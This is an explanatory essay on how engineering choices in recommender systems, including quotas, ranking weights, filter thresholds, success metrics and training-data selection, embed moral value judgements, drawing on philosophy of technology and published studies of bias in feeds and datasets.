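# How engineering choices in recommender systems encode moral values

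## How a recommender system works and where people make decisions in it

A recommender system is software that selects and orders items for each user from a larger stock. The items can be posts, songs, films, products, news stories, job openings or adverts. Unlike a search engine, a recommender system does not need a query. *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (Stray, Halevy and colleagues, 2024) points out that this matters most for news, because nobody can search for an event they have not yet heard of.

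According to Arvind Narayanan's 2023 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Amazon launched the first widely known system of this kind in the late 1990s, and Netflix followed in 2000. Amazon's early version matched customers with similar purchase histories and recommended to each what the others had bought. Social media companies adopted the technique only in the 2010s.

All of these companies have more items than anyone could look through. The New York Times publishes over 250 stories a day and has room for 50 or 60 on its home page, according to a Times data scientist in Nieman Lab's *How The New York Times incorporates editorial judgment in algorithms* (2024). Netflix had about 7,000 titles in the United States in October 2025, according to *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (2025). Instagram's Explore page, which shows people posts from strangers, draws on billions of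 items. A single service may also run several recommender systems at once. *Better Feeds* (Moehring, Cooper and colleagues, 2025), a primer by academics and former industry staff, lists separate systems for the main feed, the sidebar, suggested accounts and adverts, which can have different objectives.

### One request, from tap to feed

When a woman opens LinkedIn on her phone, the system takes a few hundred milliseconds to choose which posts to show her. *An Industrial-Scale Sequential Recommender for LinkedIn Feed Ranking* (Hertel, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes the steps. The system collects candidate posts from several sources, and a model predicts how likely she is to take each of several actions on each post. A formula combines those predictions into a single score per post, and some business rules then adjust the sorted list. Most large services work in roughly this way.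 *TGR* (2026) describes a cascade of retrieval, pre-ranking, ranking and re-ranking as the industry's standard design for a decade, although newer systems combine some of those stages in one model.

**Gathering candidates.** Scoring every item would take too long, so the system first selects a smaller set. Bekavac and Mayer (2026) found in *A Code-Level Audit of X* that X selects about 1,700 posts, some from accounts the user follows and some from accounts she doesn't. Instagram's main feed starts with posts from followed accounts only. A lightweight model picks about 700 of these, and the system then scores about 500, according to Meta's public description, *Instagram Feed AI system* (updated June 2026).

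Someone has to choose the sources and decide how much each may contribute. Engineers often set explicit quotas that allot a number of places to each objective. A post that isn't selected at this stage never gets a score, so a source with a small quota can supply only a few posts to the feed, however good its posts are. *Multi-Decoder OneRec* (2026) proposes replacing the separate sources with one shared model but keeps the quotas. At The Times, editors can instead assemble the pool of eligible stories by hand for parts of the home page.

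**Predicting what the user will do.** For every candidate, a model estimates the probability of particular kinds of engagement, meaning recorded user actions such as clicks, likes, replies, shares and viewing time. It bases these estimates mostly on how similar users behaved towards similar items. LinkedIn's model predicts likes, comments, shares and "long dwell", which means staying on a post for longer than a set time that varies with the type of post. Instagram predicts a longer list of actions, including whether the user will turn on a video's sound, skip the post, send it to a friend in a direct message, or spend more than ten seconds on the first post in the feed.

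Individually, these predictions are less impressive than people tend to assume. On most platforms, users engage with fewer than 1% of the posts they are shown, and Narayanan put even TikTok's rate at a little over 5%. The models predict much better in aggregate.

A team has to decide which actions to predict, and it can also predict things other than behaviour. For example, it could train a model to predict how a user would answer a survey question, such as whether a post was worth her time. Moehring and colleagues include such survey predictions among the ordinary inputs to ranking.

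**Combining the predictions into a score.** The system now has several probabilities for each post and needs one number to sort by. This step and the sorting together make up ranking. The usual formula is a weighted sum:

score = sum of (weight × predicted probability of an action)

The sum covers all the actions on the team's list, and each weight is a number that sets how much one predicted action counts. Suppose a member has a 10% chance of liking a post and a 2% chance of commenting on it. With both weights at 1, the post scores 0.10 + 0.02 = 0.12. Some terms can lower the score. The formula that Meta (2023) published for Explore adds weighted terms for clicks and likes and subtracts a weighted term for the chance that the user will ask to see less of such content. X has released its system's source code more than once, and *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (2026) notes that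 the 2026 release kept this additive form.

The model learns the probabilities from past behaviour. A team sets the weights by hand or tunes them towards a target it has also chosen. Together, the weights and the list of actions define the system's objective function, the quantity its builders want to maximise. Online shops have gone furthest in using profit instead of engagement as the objective, according to Stray and colleagues.

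Instead of setting fixed weights, a team can train a neural network, a model that learns patterns from examples, to produce the score directly. People then make the judgement earlier, because they must first write the rules that give each past like, follow or post a value for the network to learn from.

**Adjusting the order.** Showing items in strict order of score tends to make a poor feed. If the woman on LinkedIn often reads one prolific colleague, that colleague's posts will all score well and may fill her screen. So after scoring each item on its own, most systems re-rank the items by comparing them with one another. Explore's engineers give the example of a rule against showing the same author's items in a row. The problem is harder for music services, because a playlist has to work as a whole, and tracks that are appealing individually may not fit together.

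The team decides how much predicted engagement to give up for variety or other goals. At the Times, the newsroom has a large say in this. Editors can pin a story to the top for all readers. They can also set an "exposure minimum", a guaranteed number of appearances for each story before the algorithm takes over its placement. According to the Times, higher minimums get more stories seen but can reduce overall engagement.

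**Filtering.** Filters run at several points. Platforms remove items that break their rules before ranking begins. X filters again after ranking, removing posts that are too old, already seen by the user, or flagged as unsafe.

Many filters use a threshold, the predicted probability above which the system acts on an item or account. An online marketplace, for example, might have a model that estimates how likely each listing is to be counterfeit. If the team sets the threshold at 90%, many fakes will stay in the recommendations. Lowering it to 60% would remove more fakes, but also more listings from honest sellers. The marketplace could also demote doubtful listings, showing them to fewer people without removing them.

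Even a filter that suits nearly everyone will have edge cases, which are rare or unusual users, items or situations that the system's normal handling does not fit. The Times has an "already-read" filter that pushes down stories a reader has opened before. Reporters and editors had read their own stories, so those stories dropped off their view of the home page, and they could not tell whether the public was seeing them. The company eventually built a browser extension that lets editors inspect what each part of the page contains.

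**Display.** The finished list still needs a layout. Netflix arranges its home page in rows, such as "Top Picks for You" and "continue watching". Social feeds place adverts between posts. These adverts usually come from a separate recommender system that has its own objective but works in much the same way. *Retrieval-as-a-Service* (2026) describes a common multi-stage pipeline for advertising and recommendation.

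Designers choose how many adverts appear, which row comes first, and which feed a user sees by default. Instagram opens on a ranked feed, and users have to tap "Following" to see posts in reverse chronological order. The company could make the chronological feed the default and let users tap through to the ranked one.

**Logging.** The woman's actions in her feed become part of the training data for the next version of the model. LinkedIn updates its ranking models daily, and Explore's engineers can retrain theirs every hour.

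Most of this data is implicit feedback, behaviour that the system treats as evidence of preference without asking the user. If a listener skips a song after ten seconds, the music service records a mild dislike, though she may only have been interrupted. Companies rely on these signals because there are far more of them than ratings and because, as Gamba, Romero and Schoenebeck (2026) recount in *Agentic AI*, researchers had shown that they carry information about preference that explicit ratings miss. The other possible source is stated preference, what users say they want when asked. Explore also lets users state preferences through a "Not Interested" option on each post and a feature called "Tune Your Algorithm", in which they name the kinds of content they would like more or less of, according to Meta's *Instagram Explore AI system*.

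Engineers have to interpret the log before a model can learn from it. People pay more attention to the top of a feed than to the bottom, so a click on the first post is weaker evidence of interest than a click on the sixth. Engineers have to decide how to correct for that. They also decide which data to discard. LinkedIn, for example, keeps only a random tenth of the posts that a member saw and did not click.

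### How a team decides that a change is an improvement

Engineers change these systems all the time, and they use a success metric to judge whether a change helped. At LinkedIn the key metrics are time spent and the number of likes, comments and reshares. Hertel and colleagues report that their new ranking model raised the first by 2.10% and the second by 3.52%, and it now serves most of the feed's traffic.

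The streaming service Tubi used total viewing time. Its existing system drew on more than a dozen candidate sources and a separate ranking model, and its engineers wanted to know whether one large model could replace the lot. They ran an A/B test, an experiment that gives randomly chosen users different versions and compares the results. *TubiFM* (2026) reports a change in viewing time of +0.14%, too small to distinguish from chance. The engineers counted this in the new model's favour, since it held viewing steady and was far simpler to run. Had they judged by how many unfamiliar films people tried, the same experiment might have led them to another conclusion. (It might not have. Nobody would know without measuring it.)

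Viewing time matters to Tubi largely as a proxy, a measurable stand-in for something the team does not measure directly. Clicks on adverts are a common example, because advertisers want buyers and a click stands in for interest in buying. Narayanan uses this to explain why adverts with pictures of earwax and toenail fungus appear beneath news articles. So few people click on any advert that a gruesome picture can get more clicks than other adverts even if only one viewer in a thousand clicks from morbid curiosity. The click figure does not count the people who recoil and leave the page.

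Software can do some of the tuning. Explore has hundreds of adjustable settings, including the weights and the number of items to fetch from each source, and an optimisation program can search for good values. Staff first have to specify which settings the program may change, which metric it should raise, and how far it may let certain other metrics, called guardrail metrics, fall. The program then optimises thoroughly for that goal, even if staff chose it poorly.

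### What companies publish about their standards

Companies that run recommender systems also make public statements about the standards they intend to follow. "Published code" here means any such statement, not source code. The term covers three kinds of document, each with different readers.

A company's code of conduct for employees typically covers conflicts of interest, gifts, confidential information and the treatment of colleagues. An engineer can follow all of it and still give a comment almost any weight in the ranking.

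Many firms now publish ethical principles, under the name of AI principles, for the public, including customers and regulators. These principles set out what the company's products should respect, usually in broad terms such as fairness, privacy and accountability. Enough of these documents exist that Stray and colleagues could use a survey of them as one starting point for their list of values relevant to recommender systems.

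Community rules, such as Instagram's Community Guidelines, set out what users may post. The system removes posts that break these rules before it ranks the rest. The rules have much less effect on the order of the remaining posts.

European Union law requires platforms to set out the main parameters of their recommender systems in plain language, which gives users a rough idea of what goes into the ranking. Platforms must also explain why some parameters matter more than others.

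A company may have an employee code, a page of principles and a set of community rules. Its recommender system also has quotas, weights, thresholds and success metrics that its staff chose, often for sensible local reasons and often in different years. Each of those choices favours some people's interests over others'. What do these choices commit the company to, and does that match what it says?

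## Why a technical choice can be a moral choice

A company could answer that its weights and quotas commit it to no moral values, because a ranking formula is a tool and only the people who use tools have values. Philosophers call this view of technology the neutrality thesis. Few of them defend it, although Heyndels (2023), in *Technology and Neutrality*, notes that people with technical training sometimes treat it as obvious. The thesis seems a serious objection to the idea that engineers build moral values into recommender systems.

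### The neutrality thesis and its critics

The philosopher Joseph Pitt argues at length that technical objects do not contain values, in a chapter of the 2014 collection *The Moral Status of Technical Artefacts*, edited by Kroes and Verbeek. Pitt defines a value as a person's endorsement of a state of affairs, which moves that person to act. On this definition, steel and concrete cannot have values because they cannot endorse anything. Pitt also argues that if values were inside objects, people should be able to point to them.

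Pitt mainly argues against a story that Langdon Winner made famous in a 1980 essay. Winner wrote that Robert Moses, the official who planned Long Island's parkways, deliberately made the overpasses too low for buses, which kept Black New Yorkers who depended on public transport from reaching the beaches. Pitt imagines looking for the racism in the blueprint, which gives the height of the overpass and the depth of the roadbed. Nothing there marks the height as expressing a value and the depth as plain engineering. Pitt concludes that Moses may well have been prejudiced, but that the prejudice was in him and not in the overpass.

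Historians have since questioned both the motive and the effect. Heyndels thinks this hardly matters, because one imaginable racist bridge is enough to refute the thesis that objects *cannot* embody values. The logic is fair, but it doesn't help anyone who wants to know what real engineers do. A better example for that purpose is the city bench with bars between the seats, which stop homeless people from lying down.

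In *Is Technology Value-Neutral?*, Miller uses the bench to answer Pitt's demand, arguing that people can find the value by asking why the bars are there. Miller says that if a feature serves a value-laden purpose and has no other reasonable justification, the object embodies that value. Even the bench is arguable by this standard, since a city could say that the bars help older people stand up. Recommender systems would rarely meet Miller's condition, because almost every weight and quota has an ordinary business justification.

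Kroes and van de Poel (2014) hold in *Can technology embody values?* that a technology embodies a value if its designers built it for the sake of that value and the design can, as a result, promote it in suitable circumstances. A sea dike embodies safety because it is designed to protect people from floods. A bread knife can help keep someone alive or help kill them, but its designers only meant it to cut.

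They also distinguish between the value that designers intend, the value that the design embodies, and the value that people realise in use. Suppose the designers of a news app intend to promote diversity of viewpoints, so they add a rule meant to show readers several points of view. If the rule only varies the publisher, and five publishers run the same agency report, the design does not embody that value. If the rule does find different views but readers skip them, the design embodies the value but readers do not realise it.

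Both accounts work best where somebody had a moral purpose. Engineers make many of the choices in a recommender system with no such purpose. They need a number and pick one that seems reasonable. An older argument covers these cases too. It is about decisions, so it doesn't require values to be inside objects. Pitt accepts this argument and relies on it. He writes that all human decisions involve values, including every decision that goes into designing a product.

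### The argument from inductive risk

Richard Rudner, a philosopher of science, published the argument in 1953. Inductive risk is the risk of being wrong when drawing a conclusion from incomplete evidence. Miller illustrates it with builders who have a trusted method for casting concrete ceilings and are considering a much cheaper one. They need to decide whether the cheaper method is safe. The reasoning goes like this:

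1. Tests can make it more probable that the new method is safe, but no number of tests proves it.
2. Whoever decides can therefore go wrong in two ways, by accepting an unsafe method or by rejecting a safe one.
3. Demanding stronger evidence makes the first mistake less likely and the second more likely.
4. The two mistakes do different damage. One may bring a ceiling down on somebody, and the other makes buildings more expensive than they need to be.
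5. How much evidence is enough therefore depends on how bad each mistake would be, and the tests cannot supply that judgement.

Rudner was writing about a scientist's decision to accept or reject a hypothesis. Heather Douglas later extended his argument to earlier stages of research, such as choosing a method or classifying an ambiguous sample, where scientists can also err in either direction.

A recommender system has to act on its probabilities straight away, by showing a post or not, so somebody must have decided beforehand what to do with them. A scientist writing a report can sometimes avoid this problem by giving a probability and leaving the decision to others.

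Johnson argues in *Are Algorithms Value-Free?* that data contain the social patterns of the world they came from. Johnson therefore rejects the idea that algorithms are value-free because they only apply mathematics to facts, calling it the least sophisticated way to understand the claim that they are value-free. Even when the data come from a scanner, someone may have to weigh one mistake against another.

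Philosophers of technology have used programs that read medical images to show that a technical choice can be a moral one. To diagnose some heart conditions, doctors need to know how much blood the heart holds at each stage of a beat. Blood shows up as lighter grey on the scan, so the program counts every pixel lighter than some cut-off. The border between blood and muscle is blurred, and no principle of physics or medicine fixes the right cut-off. A higher cut-off gives a smaller measured volume, which makes no difference for most patients but can change the diagnosis in borderline cases.

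Two people can want different cut-offs from the same program, both for good reasons. A doctor who suspects a dangerous disease would rather have a false alarm than miss it. A researcher collecting statistics may prefer to miss some cases than to fill the records with patients who aren't ill. From this comes a definition: an algorithm contains a value judgement if designers with different values would have reason to build it differently, other things being equal. Plenty of algorithms contain none. Every correct program for putting names in alphabetical order produces the same list. (Deciding to rank job applicants alphabetically is another matter, as anyone called Zimmermann could explain.)

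Programmers reuse components like the one in the imaging example in many products, and the specification usually omits which kind of error its maker preferred to risk. A team can therefore adopt someone else's value judgement without knowing it.

The online marketplace that filters out counterfeit goods is in the same position. Suppose its engineers try two settings on the same 10,000 listings:

| Setting | Honest listings hidden | Fakes let through | Total mistakes |
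|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 90 | 30 | 120 |
| Lenient | 20 | 100 | 120 |

The two settings are equally accurate, but the strict one is better for buyers and the brands that the fakes imitate, while the lenient one is better for honest sellers, some of whom may live on the income from those 70 extra listings. A formula can calculate the threshold, but a person first has to decide how bad each kind of mistake is relative to the other. A better model would help everyone by making fewer mistakes of both kinds, but the team would still face the same choice about the smaller number of people affected by the remaining mistakes.

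### A test for value-laden choices

The argument can be turned into a test that a team could use in a design meeting. A choice is value-laden if:

- there is at least one reasonable alternative;
- the alternatives distribute benefits and harms differently;
- technical criteria, such as speed, cost, reliability and accuracy, do not settle which to pick.

A team asking who gains and who loses can easily consider only the user. *Recommender Systems and their Ethical Challenges*, by Milano, Taddeo and Floridi, reviews 37 works and identifies six areas of concern: content, privacy, autonomy and personal identity, opacity, fairness, and the polarisation and manipulation of society. It finds that most of the literature judged these matters from the point of view of the person receiving the recommendations, and it adds the companies that provide the system, society at large, and third parties. If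 a shop recommends a birthday present, for example, the friend who will get the present has an interest in the result but never used the shop.

If enough other people have shared their data, a system that learns from similar users can build a fairly accurate profile of someone who has told it very little. Being careful about what she shares therefore does not fully protect her from the effects of what others share.

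Milano and colleagues also sort the ways in which a system can wrong people. It can make them worse off, which they call a loss of utility, or it can violate their rights. It can do either at once, or expose people to the risk of it later. Their examples are:

| | Immediate harm | Exposure to risk |
|---|---|---|
| Utility | Inaccurate recommendations | A/B testing |
| Rights | Unfair treatment | Leaks of sensitive information |

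The right-hand column is easy to overlook. A company that stores viewing histories carelessly wrongs its users even if no one steals the data, just as a negligent doctor wrongs a patient who happens to recover. A/B testing is on the list because users may get a worse version without knowing they are in an experiment.

The same review describes a choice that passes the test. Some online shops boost unpopular items in their recommendations so that less stock goes unsold. A shop has alternatives, since it could boost these items strongly, slightly or not at all. A strong boost benefits the shop and the makers of those items, but shoppers get recommendations that suit them less well. Suppose an experiment finds that the strong boost sells 300 more of these items a week and leads 40 more shoppers a week to return what they bought. These results can't determine how many returns are acceptable for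 300 sales.

The shop could convert both figures into profit and choose the larger total, but this assumes that the shop's profit is what counts. The shop may be entitled to decide that, and Milano and colleagues accept that clearing stock can be a legitimate interest. They object to engineers describing the boost as a "bias" added to the system. The word makes the shop's interest sound like a technical flaw, when it is one side of a trade-off that someone should judge openly.

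Now suppose engineers at the shop are choosing between two formats for storing product data. Both hold the same numbers and lead to the same recommendations, so the choice doesn't affect any shopper's or seller's results. The new format loads in half the time and switching takes little work, so speed is a good enough reason to switch. This choice is not value-laden, and the engineers can make it without consulting anyone about ethics.

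The engineers need to be sure that the formats are equivalent. If the new one is faster because it rounds the numbers, products with nearly equal scores may change places. That could be harmless, but if the rounding pushes down the same small group of products every time, they face a different choice and should run the test again.

### Does the system only reflect what users want?

A company may object that it isn't distributing anything, because people click on what they like and the system gives them more of it. On this view, any values in the feed are the users' own.

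Readers' behaviour affects a personalised feed far more than it affects a printed front page. But what people do often differs from what they say they want, and someone at the company decides which of the two the system follows. Recommendations also influence the preferences they are supposed to reflect. Milano and colleagues describe how telling a user that an item is popular can make it more attractive, so more people choose it and the system recommends it more. A few items may get most of the attention partly because they were ahead early on.

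The objection also leaves out everyone except the user. When a filter hides an honest seller's listing, a buyer's clicks contain no information about what is fair to the seller, because the buyer never saw the listing.

The company could let its users make the choice. The philosophers who wrote about medical imaging recommend something similar. They would let the doctor or researcher choose which mistake to avoid or, where that is impractical, at least have the designers state their assumptions. This makes sense for a cardiologist, who knows the consequences of a false alarm. Milano and colleagues are more doubtful about leaving ordinary users to protect themselves. Adjusting the settings takes effort and knowledge, so people who understand the technology get better protection. The settings can also reveal personal information, since someone who filters out a certain kind of content has told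 the company that she finds it distressing, or at least unwelcome. And the company still has to choose the defaults for everyone who never changes the settings.

### Causing, intending and being responsible

An engineer may also object that nobody chose the harm, and it seems odd to call an accident a moral choice. In 2009, for example, a widely watched video showed an HP camera following a white woman's face as she moved but failing to follow a Black man's. Nothing suggests that HP's engineers wanted that.

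Philosophers who reject the neutrality thesis disagree about such cases. Kroes and van de Poel define embodied value by what designers intended. Cars pollute, but nobody designs them to, and by the same reasoning the camera would not embody racism. On Heyndels's broader view, a product can go against fairness by adding to existing inequality, whatever its makers intended. Miller adds that an unintended result may reveal a judgement the makers never noticed making about who their customers were and what those customers needed.

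We can ask who is responsible without settling that dispute. Suppose a team makes its video service start the next video automatically to raise viewing time, and some teenagers now sleep less. Whether the feature *caused* the lost sleep is a factual question that an experiment could help answer. The team did not *intend* the lost sleep, because their aim was to raise viewing time. Whether they are *responsible* depends instead on what they knew, what they could have found out with reasonable effort, and whether they had the power to act on it.

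People can be responsible for harm that they did not intend. Heyndels argues that ignorance is sometimes culpable, and that people who make new technology for many users have a strong duty to look for harm in advance. Kroes and van de Poel agree about the duty, despite their narrower account of embodied value. They want designers to anticipate how people will actually use a product, then monitor what happens and revise the design. If the video team sees the figures on sleep and leaves the feature as it is, it can no longer say that the effect was unforeseen, because it has decided that the viewing time is worth the effect on sleep.

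However, a team can cause harm without being at fault if no sensible check would have revealed the problem. It then owes people a prompt repair. Responsibility also doesn't always lie with the engineer who typed in the setting. If she warned her managers about the teenagers and was overruled, much of the responsibility belongs to the people who overruled her.

Pitt would approve of this focus on people. When a car's brakes fail and it hits a child, he says, the fault lies with the driver who neglected the maintenance or with whoever built or inspected the brakes, never with the brakes. He suspects that people who find values in machines want an excuse for what they did with them. Miller replies that people also use neutrality as an excuse, as arms dealers do when they say they only sell tools. At Nuremberg, Albert Speer, Hitler's architect and armaments minister, presented himself as concerned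 only with technical matters. Both worries are reasonable, and the way to address them is to name the decision and the people who made it. This is easier when the claim is about choices than when it is about a machine's moral character.

### Is the claim empty?

Pitt also argues that hundreds of decisions go into any product and that every one of them involves somebody's values. He concludes that calling a product value-laden is uninformative, because the same is true of everything people make.

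This would be a good reply to someone who said only that recommender systems are full of values, but it has less force against a claim about one particular choice. The test does separate some choices from others, since the data format failed it and the shop's boost passed. It also leaves something definite to argue about in each case, namely who gains, who loses and by how much. Some cases will be borderline. The test also doesn't measure importance, and many choices that pass will be too minor to merit discussion.

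Miller answers Pitt differently, by pointing to how long technology lasts. Accepting Winner's story for the sake of argument, Miller observes that the low bridges kept buses off the parkways long after public attitudes to segregation had changed. Software can also last a long time. As late as 2016, computers from the 1970s still controlled the United States' nuclear arsenal, and the people who program such systems have often left by the time anyone wants to replace the software.

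Recommender systems are updated often, but the updates mostly change the predictions. A weight or quota that someone set by hand applies to every request until someone revises it. A shop assistant who steers customers towards slow-selling kettles has to do it again with each customer, and can stop when one looks annoyed. If an online shop boosts the same kettles in its recommendations, the boost applies to every visitor, including those it annoys.

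## Choosing the data: which behaviour is recorded and whose

The data that trains a recommender model can favour some people over others, even if the team adds no boosts to its ranking. Engineers decide which actions to treat as signs of preference, whose actions to include and which records to throw away. They also decide how far back the data should go and which facts about users and items the model may use. Much of this feels routine, so a team can easily do it without asking who gains and who loses.

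### Which actions count as preference

A user of a social network might pause over one post, like another and accept a friend request, probably thinking hardest about the request. Agan, Davenport and colleagues (2023), in *Automating Automaticity*, argue that how much thought each action gets matters morally, because people's snap decisions tend to be more prejudiced than their considered ones. A system that learns from snap decisions may therefore pick up prejudices that its users would reject on reflection.

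The researchers tested this by asking 981 Americans to choose four films from a list of 42, each recommended by a stranger. They randomly assigned each stranger a name that suggested a particular race and gender. Some participants had five minutes and a clock that counted down in milliseconds, while others had fifteen minutes and were told this was plenty. The rushed participants were 3.1 percentage points more likely to choose a film if its recommender seemed to belong to their own group. Among those with more time, the difference was 1.4 points and only weakly significant.

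The researchers then trained one recommender system on the rushed choices and another on the unhurried ones. The first ranked own-group recommendations 2.7 places above the others, compared with about one place for the second.

They repeated the experiment with 753 white men, and neither the rushed nor the unhurried participants showed significant favouritism. This result fails to support the theory and may count against it. But the systems trained on these men's choices still ranked own-group recommendations higher, by 3.3 places with rushed data and 1.9 with unhurried data. Sorting can turn a tiny difference in predictions into a large difference in rank. If a model predicts a 10.1% chance of a click for own-group films and 10.0% for otherwise identical ones, every own-group film is ranked above every other film, even though users' behaviour barely differs.

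Agan and colleagues looked for a similar effect on a real service by examining two parts of Facebook. News Feed ranked friends' posts, which people scroll through quickly. People You May Know suggested new friends, and users reported deliberating more over these suggestions on all nine survey measures. In video calls, 662 American users shared their screens and rated how much they wanted to see each friend's post near the top of their feeds. Among posts that users wanted equally, News Feed placed those by people of the user's own race 1.19 places higher. The researchers detected no such gap in friend suggestions. In an audit of 200 users in India, which compared Hindus and Muslims, the gap in News Feed was 1.11 places. The researchers again detected none in friend suggestions, but this sample was too small to rule out a modest one.

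For 104 of the American users, the researchers could also compare what people wanted with what they did:

| Posts | Share from the user's own group |
|---|---|
| The ten that users most wanted to see | 44.7% |
| The first ten in News Feed | 50.5% |
| The last ten that users reacted to or commented on | 59.9% |

The feed fell between what users said they wanted and what they did. It showed fewer posts from people outside the user's group, and users then responded to fewer of those they saw.

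The Facebook results are weaker evidence about haste than the laboratory results, as Agan and colleagues acknowledge, because the two systems differ in other ways. The researchers also asked a different question about friend suggestions, namely how familiar the person was. Still, quick reactions are a plausible explanation for the News Feed gap.

Agan and colleagues suggest surveying a small sample of users to find the kinds of post where their behaviour departs from their stated preferences, then correcting the ranking. A company could also compare quick actions, such as hovering, with slower ones, such as commenting, and use the difference to estimate what people would choose with more thought. Both corrections assume that considered choices are the better guide. That seems right for racial favouritism, but less obviously so for a man who says he wants documentaries and happily watches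 football every night.

### Why the log leaves things out

People can only act on what they were shown, whichever actions the team logs. The log therefore holds plenty of evidence about items the system already favoured and little or none about the rest. Researchers call this exposure bias. It is a form of selection bias, in which the cases in a dataset differ systematically from those left out, and here the difference is caused by the system's own choices of what to display.

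Exposure bias can reinforce itself. Suppose a cooking site has recipes for lentil soup and tomato soup, and 10% of the people who see either one click on it. By chance, the lentil recipe has 6 clicks so far and the tomato recipe has 4. The site ranks recipes by past clicks, so it puts the lentil soup on top, where 90 people see it. Only 30 scroll far enough to see the tomato soup. The lentil recipe then gets about 9 more clicks and the tomato recipe about 3, so the lentil recipe's lead grows from 2 clicks to about 8.

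| | Lentil | Tomato | Lentil's share of clicks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past clicks | 6 | 4 | 60% |
| New views | 90 | 30 | |
| New clicks, at 10% | 9 | 3 | |
| Total clicks | 15 | 7 | 68% |

The lentil soup's share of clicks has grown from 60% to 68%, although both recipes are equally popular with the people who see them. If the views keep splitting 90 to 30, its share will approach 75%. Anyone who looks only at the click counts will think the evidence that people prefer the lentil soup is getting stronger.

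The site can avoid this mistake by also recording views. Nine clicks from 90 views and three from 30 are both a click rate of 10%. In practice, the team would also have to correct for where each item was displayed.

A recipe site can't calculate a click rate for a mushroom soup that nobody has seen. To learn whether people like it, the site has to show it to some of them in place of something it has better reason to think they want. Thirty views may not be enough. A recipe with a true click rate of 10% has about a 4% chance of getting no clicks from 30 people, so a site that stops showing recipes after 30 views without a click would drop about 42 of every 1,000 new recipes of that quality. Someone has to decide how many mediocre suggestions today's readers should put up with so that new cooks get a fair trial.

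### Who is in the data

A model learns most about the people who supply most of the data. In one widely used set of listening records from the music site Last.fm, 67% of users are men, 24% are women, and the gender of the rest is unstated. In *MovieLens-1M*, a standard set of film ratings, women make up 28% of users after the preprocessing in *Hidden Disparities in Ranking* (2026).

Ekstrand, Tian and colleagues (2018), in *All The Cool Kids, How Do They Fit In?*, found that recommender systems were more accurate for some demographic groups than for others in both of the datasets they studied. Larger groups sometimes got better recommendations, but not always, so group size does not fully explain the differences.

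In *Revisiting Popularity and Demographic Biases in Recommender Evaluation and Effectiveness*, Neophytou, Mitra and Stinson (2022) repeated the work on Last.fm and MovieLens data with a different algorithm. On their main measure, recommendations were better for men than for women in both datasets. On Last.fm, recommendations were steadily worse for older listeners when the researchers divided listeners into age groups of similar size. Listeners from countries with many users in the data also got better recommendations than those from countries with few.

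How much someone used the service, and how popular their choices were, strongly predicted the quality of their recommendations. Both varied between demographic groups, so they may explain part of the gaps. But a company should hesitate before concluding that older listeners get worse recommendations because they listen less. As Neophytou and colleagues point out, people may also use a service less because it recommends the wrong things. (The gender gap on Last.fm was also not significant on two other measures of quality, so its size depends on what one counts as a good recommendation.)

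Ekstrand and Pera (2017) found in *The Demographics of Cool* that several common recommendation methods were more accurate for dominant groups. A team that judges models by their average accuracy across users can easily choose such a method. Suppose a service has 900 male users and 100 female users. Model A makes good recommendations to 50% of the men and 30% of the women, and Model B does so for 45% of each. Model A has the higher average, 48% to 45%, so the team may choose it and never learn that it serves women much worse than men.

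Dividing the data by age can improve recommendations for some listeners. Schedl and Bauer (2017), in *Online Music Listening Culture of Kids and Adolescents*, tailored Last.fm recommendations to listeners' ages. Performance improved for every age group up to 18 and fell for adults. A music service could use the tailored version for children and the general one for everyone else, but it would need to know which users are children, and many parents would prefer it not to collect that information.

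The group that needs help can also vary by subject. For each film genre, *Hidden Disparities in Ranking* identifies the under-represented group as the one for which that genre makes up the smallest share of relevant films. Men could be under-represented in one genre and women in another, which a team would miss if it checked only the overall balance of men and women.

### What teams throw away

Researchers often remove people with too little data from their datasets, a practice called pruning. Beel and Brunel (2019), in *Data Pruning in Recommender Systems Research*, looked at 88 papers from the field's main conference in 2017 and 2018 and found that 48% relied at least partly on pruned data. They describe their count as rough. The most popular source was MovieLens, which excludes users with fewer than 20 ratings from nearly all of its datasets.

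MovieLens had sensible reasons for removing users with few ratings. Joseph Konstan, one of its founders, told Beel and Brunel that researchers need enough ratings from each person to train a model and then test it. He also said that a new user's first ratings were skewed by whatever algorithm chose the films to rate. MovieLens removed these users partly to deal with this exposure bias.

But pruning also removed a lot of people. In an unpruned MovieLens sample, Beel and Brunel found that users with fewer than 20 ratings supplied only 5% of the ratings but made up 42% of the users. The systems they tested also predicted these users' ratings less accurately, with a typical error of 1.03 stars, against 0.84 for everyone else.

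Over the whole sample the error was 0.86, and pruning cut it to 0.84 without improving any prediction. Even 0.86 understates the error for light users, because it counts each rating equally and so gives heavy users more influence. Counting each person equally would put the error at roughly 0.92. Both averages are mathematically valid, but an engineer who wants to predict as many ratings as possible has reason to prefer the first, while one who thinks every user matters equally has reason to prefer the second.

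Pruning did not change which of Beel and Brunel's six algorithms performed best, which suggests that it may do little harm when researchers only want to compare similar methods. Beel and Brunel expected heavier pruning to matter more. In *Dataset Pruning in RecSys and ML*, a bachelor's thesis supervised by Beel's group, Winter (2025) tested eleven algorithms on five datasets at increasing levels of pruning. The strictest level left only 2% of the original users in some datasets. Traditional algorithms scored higher when Winter both trained and tested them on pruned data, but this advantage largely disappeared when the test included all users. Beel recommends that researchers who cannot train on all the data should at least test on all of it.

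Fairness research can also leave people out. *Offline Evaluation Measures of Fairness in Recommender Systems* (2026) excludes users from its MovieLens data if they are under 18 or did not state their gender, age or occupation, and then drops those with fewer than five interactions. Excluding minors protects their privacy, and comparing men with women requires knowing each user's gender. But the results cannot show whether a system is fair to minors or to people who do not state their gender.

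A team that only wants to save computing time can take a random sample of users instead of dropping the light ones. This keeps light and heavy users in roughly their original proportions. Arabzadeh (2025) tested smaller samples with twelve algorithms on seven datasets and found that they could substantially cut running time and carbon emissions, with some loss of accuracy. Companies face the same choice. They cannot turn light users away from the live service, but they can leave them out of the training data or out of the test used to decide which model to release.

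### How far back the data go

Old data can reflect habits that people no longer have. A man who bought whisky every month last year but gave up drinking in March may not want a shop to use those purchases to recommend whisky in June. If the shop uses only the last 90 days of data, his whisky purchases soon stop affecting what it recommends.

Keeping only recent history can be bad for someone who rarely uses a service. Suppose a film service keeps 90 days of history and excludes anyone with fewer than 20 viewings from its training data. A woman who watches two films a month has about six viewings in that period, so she is excluded. With two years of history, she would have 48 and be included. A person who watches a film every evening is included either way. The time limit and the minimum together determine whether the model learns anything from her, though the team may see them as separate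 technical settings.

Research datasets can be far older than any company would want. The users in MovieLens-1M joined MovieLens in 2000, and researchers were still testing fairness on their ratings in 2026. Using a common dataset makes results comparable, but it provides little evidence of whether a current service treats its users fairly.

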